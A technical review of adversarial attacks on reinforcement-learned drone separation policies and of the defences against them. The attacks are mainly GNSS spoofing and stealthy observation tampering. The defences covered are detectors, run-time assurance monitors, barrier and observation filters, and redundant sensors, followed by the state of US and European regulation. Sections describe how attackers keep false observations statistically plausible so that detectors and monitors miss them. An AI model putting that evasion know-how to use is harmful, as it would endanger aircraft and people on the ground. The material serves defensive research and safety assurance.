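Some detectors examine how the policy reaches its decision. *Shapley values* divide responsibility for an output among the inputs, for instance by showing how much each part of the image contributed to a right turn. An attack that barely changes the image may still change these contributions. One detector examined the contribution of every pixel and was right 80% of the time, but it took more than 13 seconds per decision. A faster one tracked 48 values inside the network over ten steps. It was right about 90% of the time and took 0.02 seconds.

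Both detectors were trained on labelled examples of the same attack they were tested on, so the results don't show how well they would detect a different one. (ARMOR's training also uses labelled attacks to identify the faulty sensor.) The adversary also did not try to evade the detectors. Even 90% accuracy is low for continuous use. If the errors were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms, checking once a second would produce about 120 false alarms in a normal 20-minute flight.

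Panda and Guo monitor the critic instead. After each step, their method estimates how long the critic's values have followed the same pattern. If the values stay near −10 for 40 steps and then fall to about −14, the most probable length of the current pattern drops from 40 steps to one or two, and the detector raises an alarm. In simulated spoofing of a learned drone policy, they report that the method was more accurate, with fewer false alarms and missed attacks, than conventional GNSS checks and two other methods that track changes over time.

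The simulated error grew gradually over 50 steps, but by the end the reported position stayed at one fixed point however the drone moved. Almost any comparison with the drone's own movement would reveal the error. A drift that levelled off at 60 m would be a harder test, especially if it hid a dangerous gap.

### Attacks that keep observations plausible

An adversary who takes the detector into account can do less damage to avoid detection. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a one-step problem that translates easily to a drone. Suppose a neighbour reaches a junction before the drone in one-third of encounters and after it in two-thirds. An adversary who always reverses the observed order fools the drone every time. But the neighbour then appears to arrive first in two-thirds of encounters, and a detector can notice this change over many encounters.

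A subtler adversary always reverses the observed order when the neighbour will arrive first, but only half the time when it will arrive second. The neighbour then appears to arrive first in one-third of encounters (half of two-thirds), so the observations have their usual frequencies even though the drone is wrong in two-thirds of encounters. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' version, this attack reduced the average reward from 1 to 1/6, while the detectable attack reduced it to 0.

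The same reasoning applies to whole flights. Let $\rho$ be the probabilities of all possible sequences of observations and actions in normal operation, and $\rho_\nu$ the same probabilities under attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues require the adversary to keep the difference small:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

If the divergence is zero, no detector that uses only those observations and actions can do better than guessing, even with more data or a larger network.

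The new small-divergence attacks were tested on four standard simulated control tasks, none of which involved a drone. The detector predicted the next state, accumulated the prediction errors with CUSUM and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught almost all ordinary attacks but few of the new ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also found the new attacks much harder to recognise. However, the adversary could alter every number in the observation and had a model of how the system moved. An attacker who controls only a drone's satellite position reading has much less freedom.

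*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) found a similar limit for a simulated car. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during a stealthy attack than before it.

An attacker can keep false satellite positions plausible by making them drift slowly, because natural satellite errors in cities also persist and change gradually. A detector that tolerates these errors to avoid constant false alarms will also tolerate an attack that resembles them. Slow drift can sometimes be detected, however. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated gradual attacks on drones running standard autopilot software. The autopilot's own check raised no alarm, but a purpose-built analysis of the discrepancies between GNSS and inertial data found the attack in all 20 runs at every speed of drift tested. The analysis was run after the flights,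 and it raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs.

### What an independent sensor changes

In the example where satellite positions make a 150 m gap between two drones appear to be 234 m, an independent radio link that measures the distance directly would show about 150 m. The 84 m difference would be visible immediately, whether the error arrived as a jump, grew slowly or existed before take-off. To stay hidden, the adversary would also have to falsify the radio measurement and keep it consistent with the satellite positions.

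The extra sensor has to measure something that the error changes. If every reported position shifts equally, the distances between drones remain correct, so measuring those distances can't reveal the error. In Park and Yoo's simulations of such an attack, a detector that compared reported positions with measured distances raised an alarm in only 1.7% of cases, below its normal false-alarm rate of 5%. Detection became possible when some drones had an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a link to a fixed radio beacon.

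The reference's accuracy then limits what can be detected. Park and Yoo found that the slowest shift they could detect was about 2.7 times the speed at which the reference might drift, plus an allowance for noise. Adding references helped less when their errors had a common cause. With a 10% rate of simultaneous failures, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%. For the same reason, a second GNSS receiver on the same drone is a poor check against spoofing, because the false signals can mislead both receivers in the same way.

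## Correcting inputs or overriding actions in flight

Once a detector raises an alarm, software can try to keep the drone safe by correcting the policy's input, overriding its command or handing control to a simpler system. All three are forms of *run-time assurance*, in which a simpler, trusted monitor can correct or replace a complex controller in flight.

### A complex controller with a trusted backup

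*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, called Simplex. A complex primary controller, such as a learned policy, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor watches for approaching danger, a simpler backup controller keeps a safe command ready, and a switching rule decides which command the aircraft carries out. Engineers have to verify the simple parts but not the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not do the primary controller's job.

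The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up.

The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop in time. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) builds this requirement into flight plans for several aircraft. Each candidate plan includes a time to switch to the backup controller and a backup path to a set of states where the aircraft can safely remain.

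The switching rule must also specify when to return control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger passes, which can make the aircraft alternate rapidly between controllers. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as the end of a fixed period or a human decision.

None of this helps if the monitor receives the same false positions as the policy. In the earlier example, it would calculate a gap of 234 m between two drones that are really 150 m apart, and leave the policy in control. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a second monitor for failed or outdated sensor data. The F-16 system stays off when a sensor it relies on has failed, because a wrong tilt reading could make it pull the jet into the ground. The jet's pilot can then take over, but a drone would still be flown by a policy that relies on the same faulty data.

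### Fallbacks when position is in doubt

Most emergency manoeuvres need a position estimate. The open-source autopilot PX4 tries to hold its place, then to return, then to land, but none of these modes can run without a valid estimate. According to PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)*, a multicopter then stays level and loses height while it drifts with the wind. In a 5 m/s wind, a one-minute descent could carry it about 300 m sideways. A fixed-wing drone running PX4 first circles at its current height in case the position estimate recovers.

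A false position may never trigger these responses, because it can look valid. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, compares its sensors and by default lands if they disagree strongly for one second, according to its *EKF Failsafe* documentation. But if a satellite position error lasts about seven seconds, the software normally resets its position estimate to match the satellite position. The reset helps when the inertial estimate has drifted, but it can also make the autopilot adopt a false position that persists.

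Every fallback also affects other aircraft:

- **Hovering** blocks the route. If drones enter a route 30 seconds apart and fly at 20 m/s, the next one is 600 m behind and will be within 100 m after 25 seconds unless it slows down. Holding a fixed point also requires a position from another source, such as a camera.
- **Landing** eventually removes the drone from the traffic, but it may descend through other routes and on to people. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) uses hovering for brief outages and landing for lost navigation. If the drone cannot land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) weighs disruption to air traffic against the risk on the ground.
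- **Climbing** can use a barometer, which doesn't depend on satellites. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) includes a manoeuvre that moves the drone upwards before it stops. This may take it into another layer of traffic, and two drones that both climb may remain in conflict.
- **Returning** can send a drone head-on into traffic on a one-way route. Under the procedure in *DesCert* (2022), a drone that loses GPS hovers for five seconds, then flies back to its last waypoint on inertial sensors alone and lands, although its position estimate drifts on the way. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (2024) retraces the outward route and compensates for wind. Its ten outdoor flights all stayed within a 300 m radius.

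Interference across a district could trigger the same fallback in dozens of drones at once. A manoeuvre that is safe for one drone may be dangerous when dozens perform it together, which is a reason to try to keep the policy flying safely for longer.

### How a barrier function vetoes a command

A *control barrier function* calculates a safety margin $h$ and forbids commands that would reduce it too quickly. Zongo and Wei use this margin for a drone and one neighbour:

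$$h = \lVert r\rVert^2 - D^2 + \alpha\, r\cdot v$$

Here $r$ is the drone's position relative to its neighbour, $v$ is its relative velocity, and $D$ is the 100 m NMAC distance. The last term is negative when the two are approaching each other. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the closing rate, so the filter reacts earlier to fast-approaching traffic. A command is acceptable if the margin one second later satisfies

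$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, as in Zongo and Wei's tests, a positive margin can shrink by at most a fifth each second and cannot become negative.

For two drones on the same straight route, with a gap $g$, a closing speed $c$ and $\alpha$ at 5 seconds, the margin is

$$h = g^2 - 100^2 - 5gc$$

Suppose the gap is 150 m and closing at 10 m/s. The margin is 22,500 − 10,000 − 7,500 = 5,000, so it must be at least 4,000 one second later. The rear drone has three possible commands:

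| Command | Gap after 1 s | Closing speed | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 142.6 m | 7.43 m/s | 5,030 | Acceptable |
| Hold speed | 140.0 m | 10.00 m/s | 2,600 | Vetoed |
| Speed up | 137.4 m | 12.57 m/s | 250 | Vetoed |

If the policy outputs a command to hold speed, the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable command, which is to slow down. If no command is acceptable, the filter uses the one that leaves the largest margin.

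With the false 234 m gap, the margin appears to be 33,056. Holding speed reduces it to 28,976, which is still above the required 26,445, so the filter lets the drone continue. The barrier function needs a better estimate of the gap.

### Two filters, one worst-case estimate

Zongo and Wei compare two filters that estimate the gap in the same way, starting from the most dangerous traffic state that could have produced the observation. The designer chooses $R_{\max}$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the assumed error as a fraction of the 60 m position limit and the 2 m/s speed limit. At $R_{\max} = 0.7$, each position may be wrong by 42 m along each axis and each speed by 1.4 m/s.

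The filters shift the two drones' observed positions towards each other by a total of 84 m, which corrects the apparent gap of 234 m to the true 150 m. They also adjust both speeds, which raises the closing speed from 10 m/s to a more dangerous 12.8 m/s.

The *action filter* applies the barrier function to this worst case. Holding speed would reduce the margin from 2,900 to about 40, so the filter blocks that command and makes the drone slow down. The *observation filter* instead gives the policy the worst case as its input and carries out the policy's command. A policy that has learned to avoid close encounters would probably slow down as well. Neither filter requires retraining, and both need very little computation.

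Zongo and Wei tested both filters in BlueSky with a nominal policy and the danger-hiding adversary described earlier. They varied the size of the error, a fraction $R$ of the limits, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 100 episodes for each configuration. These are the NMACs per episode for the observation filter at $R_{\max} = 0.7$:

| Size of the error ($R$) | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
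| 0 (accurate data) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter cut the average by about 90% and raised the average minimum separation from 250 m to 375 m. The action filter hardly changed the number of NMACs at any setting of $R_{\max}$. Except at the most cautious setting, it seldom changed the policy's command. With $R_{\max}$ at 1 and small errors, it overrode almost every command but did not make the traffic safer.

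### Why correcting the input worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to planning. Their barrier function has a one-second horizon, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. Overriding one command can disrupt such a sequence, whereas correcting the observation lets the policy plan the rest.

Suppose two drones are each 250 m from the point where their routes cross at right angles, and both fly at 20 m/s. Even with accurate positions, the barrier rule prevents both drones from holding speed or speeding up, so they slow down by the same amount and are still due to arrive at the same time. A learned policy could let one drone go first.

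This explanation is plausible, but the choice of barrier function also matters. At $R_{\max} = 0.7$ and with $\alpha$ at 1 second, the action filter left a moderate number of NMACs. The number rose to roughly the unfiltered level at 10 seconds, and at 20 the filter was worse than no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well at all three values. A better barrier function might therefore have made action filtering more useful, and Zongo and Wei note that other researchers have succeeded by training the barrier and the policy together.

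The barrier rule also omits the drone's minimum speed of 7.5 m/s when predicting the next step. A drone already at that speed cannot slow down, yet the rule may classify slowing down as a safe command. This could hide cases where no effective command was available.

### When the correction is wrong

The observation filter works best against an adversary who makes neighbours look farther away, as in all of Zongo and Wei's tests. With both $R$ and $R_{\max}$ at 0.7, the correction can cancel the false separation exactly. If an adversary made neighbours look closer instead, the correction would add to the error. For example, if the 150 m gap appears to be 66 m, subtracting another 84 m places the front drone 18 m behind the rear one. The rear drone might then speed up to get away from it.

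The published correction can also misplace a neighbour sideways, because it shifts the drones by the full amount along each axis even if their positions on that axis are nearly the same. For example, if a neighbour appears 234 m ahead and 1 m to the left, the formula, taken literally, moves it to 150 m ahead and 83 m to the right. This puts it 171 m away, although the worst case is a neighbour 150 m directly ahead.

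The correction is also harder to apply when the drone has several neighbours. The worst case for a neighbour ahead shifts the drone's position forwards, while the worst case for one behind shifts it backwards. Zongo and Wei define the correction for one pair at a time and do not explain how they combine these shifts into the single position that the policy receives.

The designer also has to guess the size of the error. With $R_{\max}$ at 0.1, the number of NMACs remained high once $R$ reached 0.25. With $R_{\max}$ at 1, the filter caused more NMACs than it prevented when the data was accurate. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7–1.0 for dense city streets (position errors of 42–60 m along each axis) and 0.4–0.5 for suburbs (24–30 m), but one delivery may pass through both. They also chose 0.7 as the best setting from the same simulations they used to report its performance, so it might perform worse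 in a new environment.

Even at 0.7, there were 0.08 NMACs per episode on accurate data with the filter and 0.02 without it, or about eight against two in 100 episodes. If the NMACs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. But the filter could plausibly cause harm, because it makes every neighbour look up to 84 m closer along each axis than it is. Turning the filter on only after an alarm would avoid this risk in normal flight, but the drone would then depend on the detector.

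Wrong headings could also defeat the filter, which treats them as correct. Zongo and Wei warn that an adversary could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Caution also makes flights take longer, because drones slow down earlier and more often. The study does not measure this delay.

Only the action filter can offer a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. If the margin starts positive and an acceptable command always exists, the margin stays positive whatever the policy chooses. Zongo and Wei suggest that this guarantee could justify action filtering, despite its poor results, where regulators require proof. However, like the proofs described earlier, the guarantee holds only while every error stays within the assumed limit, which $R_{\max}$ sets here. It also requires that the calculated state is the worst one and that the neighbour moves as predicted.

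### Why 0.67 and 18 are not comparable

Without a filter, Zongo and Wei's policy had 0.67 NMACs per episode at $R = 1$, while Zongo and colleagues reported about 18 for an undefended policy at $R = 0.95$. This difference does not show that the later policy was safer, because the two studies define $R$ differently. In the filter study, $R$ is the size of the error in every observation, while in the robust-training study it is the probability of a full-sized error. The two adversaries also introduced different kinds of error.

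For the same reason, the observation filter's 0.08 NMACs do not show that it works better than robust training, which left about 5 NMACs under the earlier attack. A fair comparison would test both defences against both adversaries. Zongo and Wei expect the two defences to work well together but have not tested the combination.

### Guarding against every plausible state

Redundant sensors can remove the need to guess the direction of the error. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) give a drone two readings of each horizontal component of its position and velocity, eight in all, and assume that any one may be false. Their filter leaves out one reading at a time and keeps every state that fits the other seven, allowing for noise. It then finds the command closest to the original that satisfies a barrier condition for all these states.

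The researchers tested the new filter on a real quadcopter that had to stay inside a square with 6 m sides. An ordinary barrier filter let the drone leave the square when the researchers froze one position reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m. With the new filter, the drone returned and stayed inside. In the shift test, the drone also stayed farther from one edge. A constant shift is consistent with the velocity readings, so the filter cannot determine which position is correct and has to keep both inside the square.

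The test was easier than a real attack because the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first until the researchers altered it in software. Two real sensors would also disagree because of ordinary noise, and spoofing could mislead two satellite receivers at once. The safety theorem assumes that an acceptable command always exists. When none existed, the drone received a command to stop, which is reasonable inside an empty square but could block a delivery route.

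*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves how much redundancy a monitor needs. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but its reasoning also applies to drones. Suppose an attacker controls $q$ measurements and the others have no noise. A monitor that intervenes only when necessary can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be calculated after any $2q$ measurements are removed. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical readings.

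The monitor needs three independent measurements of the gap between two drones to tolerate one false measurement. With only two, a disagreement doesn't reveal which is wrong. The monitor could always act on the smaller gap, but an attacker could then force unnecessary manoeuvres by making a safe gap look small. If the attacker cannot tamper with one of the measurements, and that measurement is accurate enough, the monitor can rely on it alone.

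### Commands altered after the policy issues them

The defences described so far assume that the aircraft carries out the command the policy or filter sends. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) consider an attacker who alters the command on its way to the motors. The policy's input and output then look normal, so checking the observation cannot reveal the attack.

ASGARD adds a small neural network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. Like ARMOR, ASGARD trains a teacher that receives a description of the attack, then a student that works without one. The student summarises the last 80 states and the drone's recent commands in 15 numbers. The monitor receives this summary, the possibly altered command and a prediction of the drone's next state. It learns to reproduce the original command, and its output goes to the motors at every step, whether or not there is an attack.

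Salehi and Pattabiraman tested ASGARD on a simulated quadcopter that flew to random points. The attacks altered its pitch, roll, thrust or gain (the overall speed command), or all four together. For comparison, they trained ARMOR, which was designed to handle false sensor readings, on the same kind of attack.

| Altered commands | Policy alone: success | Policy alone: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | ASGARD: success | ASGARD: crashes |
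|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (average of four tests) | 40.5% | 47% | 50% | 36.5% | 95% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 10% |

ASGARD also handled some attacks it had not seen in training. After training only on altered pitch commands, it completed 77% of missions when the attack altered one of the other three, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training only on altered gain, it completed 74%, compared with 31% for ARMOR, but only 44% when the attack altered pitch. When an error in the roll command grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission, while ARMOR crashed every time.

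These differences are large, but a simpler defence might work as well. The monitor receives the same summary as the policy, and Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker cannot change either network. A second copy of the policy could therefore recalculate the original command instead of estimating it. Salehi and Pattabiraman do not compare ASGARD with this check. An attacker who could alter the command after it left the monitor would defeat both defences.

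The monitor is itself a neural network and has no verified backup, so it lacks the main advantage of the Simplex design. All the tests were run in simulation and excluded false sensor readings. If a false 234 m gap led the policy to hold speed, the monitor would try to deliver that command unchanged.

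## Rules and standards for learned controllers in shared airspace

In early December 2026, the main American rule for routine drone flight beyond the operator's sight and the main European rule for artificial intelligence in aviation were both still proposals. The American proposal covers what a drone must do and leaves industry standards to answer most questions about how its software is made. The European one covers how developers build machine-learning systems but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Neither proposal contains requirements written for reinforcement-learning policies like the delivery drone's.

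### Part 108 in the United States

American companies fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under waivers and exemptions from rules written for other kinds of flying. The proposed Part 108 would give them a single framework. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), package delivery and several other uses would move to it as the existing exemptions expire.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, in August 2025. Congress gave the agency 16 months to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory review office has had the final text since 10 July. The details may still change, but probably not by much. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone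 industry calls for speedy rules*, the transport department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, says the public version is "very much what's coming".

The FAA also runs trials through BEYOND, which began in 2020 as a partnership with state, local and tribal governments and entered a second phase in August 2026. These trials can supply evidence for later standards, but they don't set requirements for learned controllers.

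The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes flights at or below 400 feet (about 120 m) by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 lb (599 kg), including their load. Operators would need to get the flight area approved and have a procedure for losing contact with the drone. The fact sheet, which is only a summary, lists no procedure for a lost or false satellite position.

#### Separation by broadcast

Companies called automated data service providers could help keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft, and an operator could act as its own provider. Each drone would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions.

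Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would often have to give way to drones. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, lists the exceptions. A drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft

- broadcasts its position,
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport,
- is in the controlled airspace around a busy airport (Class B or C), or
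- is over one of the most densely populated areas (Category 5).

The FAA's proposal would require the drone to detect aircraft that don't broadcast only in Class B or C airspace and over Category 5 areas. That takes a sensor such as a radar or a camera, which could also reveal that a broadcast position is wrong. The requirement is meant to find silent aircraft, so any protection against false positions would be a side benefit. Elsewhere, a drone could apparently comply while relying on broadcasts alone, with no onboard sensor to check them against.

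Autonomy Global's *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough*, an opinion article, argues for independent surveillance for this reason. It cites a British Airways Boeing 787 that was over South Korea when its satellite position and broadcast both placed it over North Korea. Other commenters on the proposal objected that sensors for silent aircraft are too expensive and that their safety value is unproven.

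In its notice, the FAA asked whether portable broadcasting devices can warn users of a malfunction. Such a warning would reveal a dead transmitter but might miss spoofing, which can pass the receiver's own checks.

Planning for drones in shared airspace is incomplete. In February 2026 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the FAA set clear roles and technical milestones to ensure that drones can communicate with, detect and avoid other aircraft, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

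#### Automation and self-declared compliance

A *flight coordinator* would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones at once. Drone U, a training company, objects in *Part 108* that the proposal would take away a fallback by removing or severely restricting manual control. Manual control would help with some failures, but probably not in the earlier example. The rear drone had three seconds to start slowing down, and the coordinator's screen would probably show the same false 234 m gap.

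FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that drone manufacturers would seek an "airworthiness acceptance," rather than a traditional airworthiness certificate, by meeting industry standards that the FAA has approved. The manufacturer would test the design, declare that it complies and, according to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, carry full liability for that declaration.

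The requirements for a learned controller would therefore depend largely on the wording of those standards. If the relevant standard includes no test with false positions, a manufacturer could truthfully declare compliance without running one.

### SORA and the European work on AI

European operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to apply for permission to make such flights. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in 2025, and the United Kingdom introduced its own version in April 2025.

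The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, then the risk of meeting crewed aircraft, which ranges from ARC-a (almost none) to ARC-d (high). Together the scores give a level from I to VI, which determines how strong the evidence for each safety objective must be. The air risk class also sets numerical targets for avoiding other aircraft during flight. The main one is a *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it:

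| Air risk class | Highest permitted risk ratio | Highest permitted rate of losing the avoidance function |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-b | 0.66 | Once in 100 flight hours |
| ARC-c | 0.33 | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| ARC-d | 0.1 | Once in 100,000 flight hours |

These targets apply to both learned and conventional software. They fit the delivery drone's policy badly because SORA counts collisions with crewed aircraft and leaves collisions between drones to a future revision, while the near misses in Zongo and colleagues' simulations are all between drones.

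The last column is also hard to apply to false observations. An avoidance system that works as designed on a false position has not lost its function the way a broken radar has, although the drone may be just as unprotected.

#### Reinforcement learning postponed

EASA's separate work on AI follows from the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act (unrelated to the American Part 108) obliges the EU to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but the Act doesn't impose them on aircraft directly. EASA responded in late 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

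Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology, but their coverage depends on the learning method. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. An extension to reinforcement learning is planned, with no date given. The postponement is deliberate, since EASA had already defined reinforcement learning in draft guidance in 2021.

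The delivery drone's policy probably falls outside the proposal for a second reason. The proposal covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2). A policy that issues a new speed command every second without human input is closer to the "advanced automation" that EASA plans to address later.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a wider technical scope and a third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI among the aims for 2024–2027. Concept papers guide developers but are not binding, so new guidance on reinforcement learning would not be a rule. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed both the third issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. A second NPA, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) approved amendments to the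 AI Act in June, so EASA's final text will have to fit the amended version.

### Learning assurance

In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a drone must slow down when a gap closes too fast, an inspector can find the line responsible. The delivery drone's policy has no such line, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights that training adjusted together.

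The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge. It separates *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service. A delivery drone with a fixed policy is a learned system, which makes it easier to assess because engineers can test the same version that flies.

EASA uses *learning assurance* as a substitute for line-by-line traceability. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces learning assurance to a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. In *Certification of AI systems by 2025*, Lopez (2021) sets out to explain the four parts of EASA's approach: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and the reduction of remaining risk.

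Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represents them. They keep separate data for testing, show that the network performs well on it, and check that the software installed on the aircraft behaves like the network they trained. These steps suit a network that recognises aircraft in photographs. Several of them have no obvious counterpart when a policy produces its own training data:

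| Requirement | Recognising aircraft in photographs | Keeping drones apart by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Engineers collect images for each kind of weather, light and distance | Engineers choose the traffic, but the policy's actions help determine which gaps and speeds occur |
| Correct answers | People can check every label | The simulator scores results and records no correct action |
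| Separate test data | Engineers set aside images from other flights | New random traffic usually comes from the same simulator |
| Reuse of tests | A new version can face the same images | A new version acts differently and so meets different situations |

#### Data that changes with the policy

As training succeeds, close encounters become rare, so the newest data contains few examples of the most dangerous situations. Engineers could record all two million of the delivery drone's training steps, but most of that record would come from earlier, worse versions of the policy, so it would not show what the final version will encounter.

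Retraining the shared policy also changes the traffic, because all the neighbouring drones fly differently afterwards. A company that adds drones with different software would create encounters that neither policy was trained on.

#### A reward in place of correct answers

Because there is no correct action to check, the reward is the nearest thing to a written requirement, and an inspector can read it. In Zongo and colleagues' simulation, passing a neighbour at 10 m incurs nearly the same penalty as passing at 90 m, although only the 10 m pass is close to a crash. A policy that maximises this reward could therefore accept one very close pass to avoid two wider ones. Learning assurance for reinforcement learning would need someone to review such trade-offs, much as engineers now review requirements.

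#### Generalisation from related steps

A network *generalises* if it performs about as well on new data as on the data used to develop it. For $N$ independent test examples, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) limits how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2N}}$$

For 10,000 independent photographs, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. But 10,000 one-second decisions by a drone are not independent, because each affects the next. If they came from ten long flights, a cautious engineer might count only ten independent examples, which would raise the limit to 39 percentage points.

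More simulated flights easily narrow this statistical margin, and reinforcement learning has an advantage here because a simulator can produce rare encounters on demand. But more flights cannot reveal errors that the simulator leaves out. Zongo and colleagues' simulation contains no slow drift in position, so a million further flights in it would not show how the policy handles such drift. A second simulator built by other people, or sensor errors recorded on real flights, would be a better counterpart to separate test data.

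Developers could keep the simulator, the reward and the model of sensor errors under the same configuration control as conventional requirements. They should also record the random seeds, because robustness can vary between training runs. Part 108 would require manufacturers to keep test data and configuration records, which could include all of these.

### Standards from industry

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing the main standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. Their joint committee has worked since 2019. Its slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list two published documents, a statement of concerns from 2021 and a taxonomy from December 2024, but not yet the standard itself. The committee has aimed the first edition at supervised learning that finishes before the system enters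 service, so its publication alone would not settle what must be demonstrated for a reinforcement-learned policy.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function with run-time assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a backup. This is probably the most practical existing way to make a safety case for a learned policy, because the case can rest on the monitor and the backup. But the standard addresses a function that misbehaves, so it does not solve the problem of a monitor that receives the same false position data as the policy.

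#### What a risk ratio leaves out

Standards for detect-and-avoid systems specify results instead of methods. RTCA DO-365 applies to larger unmanned aircraft, and ASTM F3442 to smaller ones that must avoid crewed aircraft. RTCA has also standardised ACAS sXu, the small-drone version in the collision-avoidance family that includes ACAS Xu.

ASTM F3442 sets a maximum risk ratio of 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their positions and 0.30 for those that don't. If 1,000 simulated encounters with broadcasting aircraft would produce 100 near mid-air collisions without an avoidance system, a drone with one may have at most 18.

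Because the ratio is an average, it can hide complete failure under false observations. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when the reported positions are accurate and 1 when they are false, meaning that it then gives no protection at all. If a fraction $p$ of otherwise similar encounters involves false positions, the overall ratio is

$$0.05(1-p) + 1 \times p$$

This stays within 0.18 as long as $p$ is below about 14%. Under the strictest SORA target of 0.1, $p$ could still be about 5%. A system could therefore pass even if an attacker could remove all its protection in one district by falsifying positions there. The ratio could exceed 1 during an attack, because a false observation can lead a drone into an encounter it would not otherwise have had.

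### A fault, an attack or neither

A reflection from a building and a spoofing attack can put the same 60 m position error into an observation. The policy responds identically to both, but different engineers usually handle them. Safety engineers ask how often a fault occurs and how much harm it does. Attacks have no natural rate of occurrence, so security engineers focus on preventing access and responding to incidents. A false position can end up covered by neither approach.

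Part 108 treats attacks mainly as a security matter. The FAA's fact sheet says manufacturers would have to protect aircraft from "intentional electronic interference", but the legal term, "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", is narrower. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) explains that it covers malware and attacks through the software supply chain, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

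It is unclear whether spoofing should be treated as radio interference or as a cybersecurity threat. It works by radio from outside and needs no access to the drone's computers, as with jamming, but it changes the data the drone uses, as a hack does. The FAA has not prescribed a cybersecurity standard for manufacturers, although it expects to accept one with requirements similar to the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A framework built around protecting networks could leave the satellite receiver largely unexamined.

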